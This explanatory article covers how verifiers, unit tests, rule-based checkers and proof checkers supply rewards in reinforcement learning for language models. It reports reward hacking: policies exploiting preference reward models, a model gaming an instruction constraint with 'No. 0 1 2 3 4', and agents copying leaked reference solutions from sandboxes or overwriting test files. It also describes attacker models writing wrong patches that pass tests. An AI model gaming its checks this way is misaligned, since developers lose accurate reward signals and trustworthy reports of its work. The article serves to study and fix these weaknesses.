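# Verifier models and rule-based checks as reward sources in reinforcement learning for language and vision models

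## What is a verifier, and how does its verdict change a model?

A verifier is a program or a second model that automatically scores the outputs of a model in training. It may be a line of code that compares two numbers, a suite of software tests, or a large language model that marks essays. Its scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and shifts towards the kinds of attempt that scored well. Developers now use this method to train most language models that reason at length before answering, and they have extended it to models that work with images.

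A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and randomly samples one according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Training on large amounts of existing text first sets the probabilities, and reinforcement learning then adjusts them. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and they call each complete output it samples for a task a response.

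### The training loop

Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the training loop to three steps: sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. In one example, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20. It writes out its reasoning and puts the final number in a box, a convention from mathematical typesetting. The code extracts the boxed number with a short search pattern and compares it with the stored reference answer, 77. A match earns a reward of 1. For a programming task, unit tests replace this comparison by running the submitted function on known inputs. A function meant to return Fibonacci numbers earns the reward only if it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

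Training requires scoring too many responses for people to mark them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question, or about 5.3 million scored responses in total. During that run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to imitate at this stage, so the improvement came from the rewards.

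The rewards reach the model through an update rule. The one DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and credits a response with whatever it earns beyond that. GRPO drops the second network and uses the average reward of the other attempts at the same question, together with the response's own, as the expectation. If the policy samples $G$ responses and the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

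$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The update raises the probability of a response if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. In the basic form, every token in a response gets the same advantage, so when a response makes a mistake halfway through but still reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the mistake too.

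Clipping and a drift penalty both limit the update. With clipping, once a probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, pushing it further in the same direction gains nothing in that round. The penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This second limit can be very loose. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe that trains on mathematics before other subjects, omits the penalty to encourage exploration, which leaves the verifier's verdicts with a large influence on the final policy.

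### A group of eight

Suppose the policy samples eight responses to one question, and the verifier accepts only the two that are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each accepted response gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each rejected one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The advantages sum to zero over the group, so the update moves probability from the six rejected responses to the two accepted ones.

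If the verifier also accepts one of the six wrong responses, the mean reward rises to 0.375, the standard deviation rises to 0.484, and all three accepted responses get +1.29. The formula uses only the rewards, so it treats the wrong response exactly like the two correct ones. The wrong response is now pushed up by 1.29 instead of down by 0.58, and the two correct responses are pushed up about a quarter less than before.

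| Accepted out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | 0 for all |

The bottom row covers groups with identical scores. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The rewards then do not change the policy, whether it got everything right or everything wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that such groups are common even with a correct verifier. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and keeps only groups with at least one accepted and one rejected response.

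By the same arithmetic, a single verifier error has a large effect. When the policy cannot yet solve a question and all eight responses are wrong, a correct verifier would give the group no influence. If the verifier accepts one of them, that response gets an advantage of +2.65, which is more than a correct response gets when two succeed, and the group has no correct response to offset it. DAPO's filter does not remove the group, because it depends only on verdicts and one of them is now an acceptance. Conversely, if the policy has mastered a question and the verifier rejects one of eight correct responses, perhaps because the answer is written in an unusual way, that response gets −2.65.

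Dr. GRPO, another variant, does not divide by the standard deviation, which makes these values less extreme. The lone accepted response gets +0.875, and the signs do not change. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", because the method does not take into account why a response scored 1.

### Training reward, true reward and two kinds of error

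The training reward is the score the verifier gives, and the true reward is the score a perfect verifier would give. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects.

Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts. False positives lower precision, and false negatives lower recall. In the group with one wrong acceptance, precision is two in three and recall is 100%. A verifier can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, one that accepts only exact copies of the reference answer will have near-perfect precision but will reject many correct responses.

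Precision also depends on the policy. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, and half of the policy's responses are correct, then 90% of the accepted responses are correct. On a hard task where only 5% of the policy's responses are correct, the same verifier has a precision of 32%, and about two in three rewards go to wrong responses. Precision measured on one model's answers to easy questions may therefore not predict precision in training on hard ones. The verifier's error rates can also shift as the policy changes.

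The designer decides what counts as "correct". Usually it means that the final answer is right. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive, even though the answer check worked correctly.

Training reward and true reward can diverge during a run. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with learned reward models, using a fixed "gold" model in place of human judges so that true reward could be measured throughout. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the finding that as the policy moved away from its starting point, gold reward first rose, roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. The later paper calls this decline overoptimization, in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. Noise alone doesn't seem to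 explain the fall. In the 2022 paper's toy model, where the proxy equals the gold reward plus well-behaved independent noise, optimization wastes some effort on the noise but the gold reward keeps rising. A decline suggests systematic errors that the policy can learn to exploit. Raising the training reward without achieving the intended task is called gaming the verifier or, more commonly, reward hacking.

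### The families of verifier

Rule-based checkers are fixed code that compares a response, or some measured property of it, with a reference or a constraint. They suit numerical answers, multiple-choice options and instructions such as a word limit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists visual tasks that researchers have also checked this way, including reading text in an image, counting objects and locating them, all of which have well-defined targets. Execution-based checkers run the response. Unit tests do this for programs, and the proof checker Lean does it for mathematical proofs written in its formal language.

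A model verifier is a neural model that judges whether a response is correct, typically given the reference answer. Generative verifiers write out some reasoning before the verdict, while discriminative verifiers output the verdict directly. A model verifier may recognise a correct answer in a form that no programmer wrote a rule for, but it has weaknesses of its own and takes compute to run.

When a task has no reference answer, a model called a rubric judge can score the response against a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes one common form, in which each criterion has a positive or negative weight and the judge marks it as met or not met. The reward is the sum of the weights of the met criteria divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a rubric has two merits worth 5 and 3 and one fault worth −4, a response with the first merit and the fault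 scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a rubric is still a proxy, so it can omit something that matters even when the judge applies it correctly.

Process reward models score the steps of a solution as well as, or instead of, its final answer. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version in which each step gets a score and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after that token. Tokens in an early mistake and tokens in a later recovery can therefore receive different advantages.

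### From human preferences to automatic checks

Learned rewards came first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing agents on goals that nobody could write down as a formula, such as a backflip. Having people score the agent directly would have taken far too much time. Instead, the researchers showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model then scored the agent. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and some new behaviours took only about an hour of their time. People kept comparing clips while the agent trained, and Christiano and colleagues found that this prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

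Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Labellers compared outputs, a reward model learned to predict their preferences, and PPO trained the policy using the reward model's scores as the reward. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This kind of reward model predicts what people will like rather than checking whether an answer is right.

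Other researchers were already using correctness as the signal. Lambert traces the line back to STaR and TRICE, methods from 2022 and 2023 that used known answers to train models to reason in writing, and to VinePPO, which gave all-or-nothing rewards on mathematics problems. The name arrived with Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, an openly published recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. They called their last training stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It kept the existing setup and swapped the reward model for a function that returned 10 for a verified response and 0 otherwise. (The team had first thought of "RL with Ground Truth rewards", Lambert recalls, but code and instruction-following tasks can have many correct responses and no single true one.)

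Tülu 3 trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them school and competition mathematics and half instructions with checkable constraints. It used PPO; GRPO became the usual algorithm for RLVR only later. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH set. Two side findings have held up. Adding a reward model's score to the verified reward made results noisier. Runs that drifted further from the starting model typically scored lower on average across all evaluations, a reminder that an exact check on one task does not protect performance on others.

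*DeepSeek-R1* made the approach famous two months later. For mathematics, code and logic, its reward was the equally weighted sum of two rule-based scores, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek used no neural reward model on these tasks because it had observed that such models are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and because retraining them would take substantial computing power and complicate the process.

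DeepSeek's published evidence for the first reason comes from a reward model that predicts preferences. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, and trained one of them on 66,000 pairs of responses to predict which was more helpful. When that model supplied the reward, the score rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, so DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. This is good evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a model of human preferences. It doesn't test a model verifier that is given the reference answer and only has to decide whether two answers agree, which is an easier job. DeepSeek did use its DeepSeek-V3 model to compare responses with reference answers when selecting examples for supervised training, but there the verdicts weren't a reward that a policy could learn to exploit.

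Relying on rules also limited what the model could practise. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from the training questions because their correctness was hard to determine, and it posed its 22,000 science questions as multiple choice. For tasks with no reliable reward signal, such as writing, it used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

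## Which correct answers do rule-based checkers reject?

Rule-based checkers reject some correct answers even on mathematics problems with one final answer, which are close to the best case for them. This happens mostly because of how the policy writes the answer. For example, it may write one half as 1/2, 0.5, 50% or `\frac{1}{2}`, which is LaTeX, the typesetting language that models usually use for mathematics. The checker has to find the final answer in the response, put it into a standard form (normalisation) and test whether it equals the reference answer, and it can make an error at any of these steps.

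### From response to verdict

The code finds the answer by searching for a pattern, such as a box or a line starting with "Answer:". If a response ends with "so the probability is 50%" and the code looks only for boxes, it finds nothing and scores the response 0 without running the later steps.

The blog post *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) scores the same 4,000 responses in three ways. The responses are answers by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH set. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but the model had been trained to box its answers. A checker that looked only for the "Answer:" line accepted 18.55% of the responses. Once it also looked for boxes, it accepted 78.15%. A third checker, which compares answers by symbolic algebra instead of as text, accepted 96.35%.

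Normalisation removes differences that shouldn't matter. Typical code deletes spaces and dollar signs and turns `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction, into `\frac`. Percentages are harder to normalise, because deleting the sign turns 50% into 50, which is wrong, and leaving it in can make the algebra software fail. Some checkers therefore accept any response that matches the reference, a hundredth of the reference or a hundred times the reference. If the reference is 0.5, they accept 50%, but also 50 and 0.005.

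The final comparison may work on characters, numerical values or algebraic expressions. For a reference of `\frac{1}{2}`, the usual outcomes are:

| Answer in the response | Compared as text | Compared as numbers, if the code can evaluate fractions | Compared by symbolic algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\frac{1}{2}` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| 1/2 | Rejects, unless a rule rewrites fractions | Accepts | Accepts |
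| 0.5 | Rejects, unless a rule covers this case | Accepts | Accepts |
| 50% | Rejects | Accepts if normalisation divides by 100 | Accepts if normalisation divides by 100 |

A symbolic algebra checker subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero, so it treats 2√2 and √8 as equal. It may also accept answers that don't complete the task. If the task is to expand (x − 1)², a response that repeats (x − 1)² may pass because it is algebraically equal to the reference.

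### Math-Verify

The usual open-source tool for this job is Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*. It searches for answers using patterns ordered from the most specific format to the least, and if a pattern matches several times, it starts with the last match. It then converts the answer into an expression in SymPy, a Python algebra library, and repairs small faults. For example, `frac13` becomes 1/3, 10 cm becomes 10 and 10% becomes 0.1. It compares answers first as text, then as numerical values within a set precision and by symbolic simplification. It has separate rules for sets, intervals and matrices.

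Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that average scores rose by 4.66 points when the company used the Math-Verify library to re-score 3,751 models on 1,324 hard MATH problems. The old checker required a fixed closing phrase and did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled because these models usually boxed their answers, a format the old checker couldn't parse.

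Math-Verify deliberately rejects some correct answers. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the response 1 < x < 2, although both describe the same numbers. Otherwise, a policy asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by copying the question. Hugging Face also advises turning off the repair of malformed operators during training, so that only valid LaTeX earns the reward. This makes sense in training, where the reward affects how the policy writes as well as what it answers, but it would understate a finished model's ability in an evaluation.

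### How settings change the verdict

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, independent researcher Xin (2026) audited four checker configurations for false negatives without asking anyone to judge answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so any rejection of a rewrite is a false negative. Two of the configurations were Math-Verify with different extraction settings. Another was a string normaliser from DeepSeek's mathematics work, and the last was a cascade that tries an exact text match, then a numeric comparison with a tolerance, then SymPy.

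| Configuration | Rewrites scored | Accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

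The sample sizes differ because Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle. The string normaliser's 95.2% therefore excludes sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejected. Adding the excluded forms back, using Xin's figures, gives a range of roughly 42% to 87% on the full 31,266 rewrites, with the normaliser and the cascade scoring about the same. Unlike the normaliser, the cascade was right every time it returned a verdict, and it fell short only because it returned none for the remaining rewrites.

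Neither Math-Verify row tests the library with both extractors together, the setting that Hugging Face documents as the default and recommends for responses. Xin instead calls the LaTeX-only setting the default. In both configurations, whether `\frac{1}{2}` is accepted depends on whether a full stop follows it, but in a real response the full stop usually falls outside the box. The audit does show that settings alone matter a great deal, since the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

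Xin also tested wrong answers that were off by one. Three configurations rejected all of them. The cascade rejected them all when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all from 10,000 upwards, because it accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, which is a margin of 1 at 10,000. Its false positive rate averaged over all sizes was 16.0%, which doesn't show this threshold. Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, where answers can be large. Comparing whole numbers exactly would stop the cascade from accepting them.

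A missing software package can have a similar effect. One reward class in PyTorch's documentation compares answers symbolically if Math-Verify is installed and as plain text if it isn't. The accuracy reward in the *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, chooses a method for each pair of answers. It uses Math-Verify when both answers can be parsed and compares normalised text otherwise.

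Training can also change how the policy writes its answers, so a fixed checker's error rate can change as well. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also scores Qwen3-8B after it was trained by distillation to reason more briefly. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 18.55% to 84.97% under the checker that looks only for "Answer:", but fell from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify. The trained model had begun to put answers such as "Evelyn" or "north" on an "Answer:" line with no box, and Math-Verify did not extract them. A second pass that boxed those answers before checking recovered 3.23 points, nearly all of the drop.

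### Failures that cluster

The audit included no model training, and its artificial rewrites don't measure how often a policy produces each answer form. Gupta and Joshi report that on real responses, too, rule-based checkers fail mostly by rejecting correct answers. Under GRPO, the effect of these rejections also depends on whether they cluster on the same prompts.

In the earlier example of a group of eight with two correct responses, a checker that rejects 10% of correct responses would reject both in one such group in a hundred if the rejections are independent. When it rejects only one, the other gets an advantage of +2.65 instead of +1.73, so the group still pushes the policy towards a correct response. But if both responses write the answer in the same form and the verdict depends only on that form, the checker rejects both in one group in ten, and the policy learns nothing from the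 question. Sampling the question again won't help much if the policy keeps writing the answer that way.

To see how strongly errors cluster, Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The correlation of errors within a group was 0.530, on a scale where 0 means no clustering and 1 means that all eight share the same outcome. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent responses:

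$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.530} \approx 1.70$$

Errors clustered strongly for square roots (0.685), intervals (0.664) and fractions (0.469), but hardly at all for trailing whitespace (0.093) or units (−0.001). So the punctuation problems that were most common in the audit are not the most likely to make a checker reject every correct answer in a group.

The figure of 0.530 probably overstates how much the checkers' own mistakes cluster, because eight responses to a hard question tend to fail together under any checker. Xin computed the figure from verdicts, without human judgements of which responses were correct, and did not separate out the effect of shared difficulty.

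Xin's comparison of rules on these responses is easier to interpret. Switching from exact text matching to the most flexible rule reversed the sign of at least one advantage in only 0.83% of groups and lowered the share of groups with eight identical rewards from 67.0% to 64.8%. On this evidence, strict matching leaves a group without a signal more often than it reverses an advantage. Both effects are far smaller than the gaps on artificial rewrites, apparently because most of the responses gave clean, boxed answers, on which the rules agree.

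No rule was best for every answer format. Human annotators labelled 5,556 of the responses, a sample that over-represents awkward formats and disagreements. Numerical comparison agreed with the annotators on 100% of answers with a unit, compared with 60.3% for exact matching, but exact matching agreed more often on answers with a trailing full stop (83.8% compared with 75.0%).

### Format rewards

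Other rules check the format of a response but not its answer. The format reward in *Reward Function*, part of the documentation for Swift, another training library, follows DeepSeek's convention of putting the reasoning in one pair of tags and the answer in another. Fireworks AI's *Reward Functions Overview* shows that such a rule can be a single search pattern, which requires the tags in the right order and allows any text between them, including none. The rule checks whether a program can separate the reasoning from the answer, so a response can pass even if its reasoning is unsound or missing.

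Developers often add the format score to the accuracy score with a small weight. One function in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.environments.rewards* gives format 10% of the total by default. Under GRPO, the format score may still have a large influence despite its small weight. If all eight responses are wrong and one has the right format, the rewards are 0.1 and seven zeros. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.1, so the formatted response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct one. The format score stops affecting the update once every response has the right format.

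### Length and keyword constraints

Instruction-following rewards check requirements such as a maximum number of sentences or a word that must appear three times. *VerIF* (2025) distinguishes these hard constraints, which simple code can verify, from soft ones such as style, which need judgement. IFEval, the best-known test of hard constraints, has 25 templates, each with a short Python function that counts or searches. It reports a strict score and a loose score, which ignores the first or last line and some font markers so that an opening such as "Here is your summary" does not break a constraint.

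Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new constraints for testing and 29 for training, because most models had overfitted to IFEval's small set of constraints. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with GRPO, adding up the rewards for the constraints in each prompt. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on the new test. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the general quality of responses, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, where models trained on constraint rewards tend to obey the constraint at the expense of the recipe.

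The checking functions made no mistake here. They measured the constraint and ignored the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, express the gap with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$,

$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid y, x) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The checker stands in for the first term on the right, which is high when the response meets the constraint. The reward omits the second term, which is high when the response is a likely answer to the request without the constraint. In one of their examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. It returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full credit.

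Training on such a reward strengthens the tendency. Across five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Yoon and colleagues found that average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. To counter this, they added a small bonus for responses that were about as likely, given the request alone, as the original model's answers. They removed the reward altogether when likelihood exceeded an upper limit, because rewarding likelihood without a limit had produced repeated phrases. Quality then held at 4.59, but constraint satisfaction rose only to 34.64%, less than half the original gain.

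### Schema checks on tool calls

When a model uses an external tool, it writes a structured message that names a function and supplies its arguments. A schema check confirms that the function exists and that the required arguments are present and have the right types. This shows only that the software can execute the call. A request for the weather in Paris passes even if the user asked about Rome, and so does a call to the wrong tool or an unnecessary call. Comparing the call with a stored reference call would catch these errors, but it can also reject correct calls, just as an exact match rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. For example, two searches with differently worded queries may serve the user equally well, but an exact comparison accepts only the one that matches the reference.

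## How far can tests, tools and proof checkers be trusted?

Unlike the checks on tool calls, which examine only what the model wrote, execution-based checkers run the response and test what it does. For a programming task, the training system copies the submitted code into a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and network access, and runs the tests there. It usually gives a reward of 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. For an agent that works in a command line, the tests may inspect the files it leaves behind. Any program that passes the tests earns the reward, whatever its style, even if it fails on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi find that execution-based checkers therefore tend to err by accepting incorrect responses, unlike rule-based ones.

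### A wrong function that passes

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list, and the policy writes this:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

The function sorts the list and takes the second item from the end. It goes wrong when the largest number occurs twice.

| Input | Correct output | Function's output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
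| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | Pass |
| [10, 40, 30] | 30 | 30 | Pass |
| [−5, −1, −3] | −3 | −3 | Pass |
| [7, 7, 4] | 4 | 7 | Fail |

With only the first three tests, the function earns full reward. If six of eight responses make this mistake and two remove duplicates first, all eight pass and the group has no effect on the policy. If one of the correct responses crashed instead, the update would reinforce the other seven, including the six wrong ones. With the fourth test added, only the two correct responses pass, and the update favours them.

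### How often do real test suites have gaps?

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for incorrect patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Each task includes the project's tests and the fix its developers adopted, known as the gold patch. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write such incorrect patches and ran them in the task's own container. In two further rounds, Claude was given the logs of its failed attempts. At least one incorrect patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks, reported as 28.5% in the paper's first version. Claude succeeded on nine of those 14 tasks in the first round.

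Gupta and Joshi quote the 28.5%, but Rajan has since corrected it. The first version assumed that every patch from the attacker was wrong. Rajan then compared the patches' behaviour with the gold patch's and found that on three of the 14 tasks only the correct fix had passed.

| What counts as a gap, on the same 49 tasks | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any passing patch from the attacker (first version) | 14 | 28.6% |
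| A passing patch that behaves differently from the gold patch | 11 | 22.4% |
| A passing patch that a human reader labelled as a hack | 8 | 16.3% |
| A passing patch that differs on an input stated in the bug report | 4 | 8.2% |
| As in the second row, with a stronger attacker (one run) | 28 | 57.1% |

The stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, saw 30 lines of the gold patch, which a policy in training would not see. Without those lines, its success rate was 32.0%. All 49 tasks come from two projects, Astropy and Django, so none of these figures is a good estimate for the whole benchmark. On R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, the attack succeeded on 4 of 16 tasks with one attempt at each. Rajan hadn't stored those patches and couldn't compare them with the correct fixes, so the true count may be lower.

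These rates measure what a determined attacker can get past the tests. A policy that is attempting to fix the bug will get a wrong patch past them less often. Rajan also examined attempts that had already earned a reward in public training data. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 rewarded attempts were wrong (2.3%), and in the SWE-smith data 324 of 5,016 were (6.5%). In two of the nine cases, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developers had bundled into the same change, so a patch that did nothing about the reported bug could still get full reward. Models made all of these judgements, and the search will have missed some errors, so the figures are best read as rough minimums.

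The first version had also reported that 134 models passed the flagged tasks about 14 points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, which suggested that the models were benefiting from the gaps. Rajan later found that randomly chosen tasks produced a difference that large 8% of the time, and that most of the original difference reflected how easy the tasks were to pass at all.

Newer benchmarks have gaps too. Sonnet 5.5 found one in 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2. One passing patch was supposed to rewrite search queries and consisted of a 16-entry table of the tested queries. (Gupta and Joshi describe a similar weakness in a logic benchmark whose checker tests only the labels that a rule predicts, so a list of labels can pass as a rule.)

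### When the repair is wrong

Extra tests written to block wrong patches can have bugs of their own. Rajan had a model write such tests and then ran them on the gold patch. The gold patch failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, a defect rate of 61.9%. One test checked that Django's `escape()` function decodes HTML entities, but the function is supposed to encode them. In training, a test like this would reject correct patches.

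A model acting as judge missed most of these defects. In a run without the check against the gold patch, the judge classified seven of eight weak suites as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A test that passes on both the correct and the wrong patch does not screen out the wrong one, so Rajan's later procedure keeps a test only if it passes on the correct patch and fails on the wrong one. It produced such tests for 290 of the 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

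### Training on a leaky suite

An audit of test suites doesn't show how the gaps affect a policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested this with a preregistered experiment, fixing the main hypothesis and the threshold for judging it before any results came in. The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. A companion project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise.

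Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small coding model, with GRPO on 250 exercises. Five 400-step runs rewarded responses that passed the original tests, and five otherwise identical runs rewarded responses that passed the extra tests instead. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both groups of models on 292 exercises not used in training.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. Held-out accuracy was 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss of up to 1.5 points as negligible. Both groups improved on the starting model, so failed training does not explain the small gap. The leaky tests mainly made the policy look better during training.

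Many of the apparent false positives were also correct programs. Zhang classified all 2,821 responses that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that 47.6% were wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test or an input that the task didn't allow.

### Why the false positives did not grow

Wrong programs made up a roughly constant share of the accepted responses during training, even though GRPO reinforces whatever passes. The share was about 15% in samples from the untrained model, 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.

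But within a group, the reward does not favor wrong programs that pass the tests over correct programs. For false positives to spread, there must be a behavior that gets wrong programs accepted and that the policy can produce more often. The gaps in MBPP offered few such behaviors because they were specific to particular exercises. On exercises that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training, 45.9% of accepted responses were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. In the largest recurring cluster of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick for the policy to converge on.

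Zhang also sampled the untrained models on the exercises behind 11 clusters of recurring wrong outputs. In nine clusters, the wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as it was after training. This suggests that the tests accepted errors the models already made and that the models learned few new ones from training.

In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted response, every accepted response was a false positive, so training reinforced only code that failed the extra tests. This put some pressure on the model towards wrong programs but produced no measurable growth. Zhang then ran 800 steps with two other small models and again found none, although for one of them the experiment had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

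Zhang calls this explanation exploratory, and it comes from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions. A more capable model on longer tasks may find a shortcut that works across many of them. The experiment still supports a precaution that takes little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 responses per exercise from the model and measured how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This predicted well which exercises would produce false positives during training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

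### Leaky sandboxes and agent tasks

A sandbox can contain a shortcut that works on many tasks. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes training on a mixture of agent tasks, found that some containers still held the reference solution, for example in the project's version history or a software cache. In one early run, the policy recovered such code in 12.33% of its attempts at the CodeWorld task set, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. More tests wouldn't have caught this, because the copied code was correct. The developers removed the leaks and also protected the test files, since some policies learn to overwrite them.

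In the same project, a model that graded the agent's work was too lenient about invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated reward collapses on one task set. The developers tightened the execution checks, shortened the attempts, and ended any attempt that made a malformed call, giving it zero reward. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps they report.

Like short test suites, checks on an agent's finished work can test too little. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the agent must write a program that draws random numbers from a given distribution. Rajan found that a program that failed on skewed distributions passed because the grader tested it only on the standard normal distribution, which is symmetric. A grader for a scientific task checked only the number of rows in each table and the minimum value, so it accepted tables in which the locations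 of the optima were not numbers. Such cases were uncommon in Terminal-Bench 2, where four of the 142 passing runs that Rajan replayed were wrong.

### What Lean's kernel certifies

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas tests try only a few. In Lean, a theorem is a formal statement, and the policy writes its proof as a series of commands called tactics. Lean turns these into a fully detailed proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules, so an argument with a gap earns no reward, however persuasive it is.

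Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) point out in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* that the kernel certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. It does not certify that the statement captures the intended problem, that the problem itself was correct, or that the code around the kernel assigns rewards properly.

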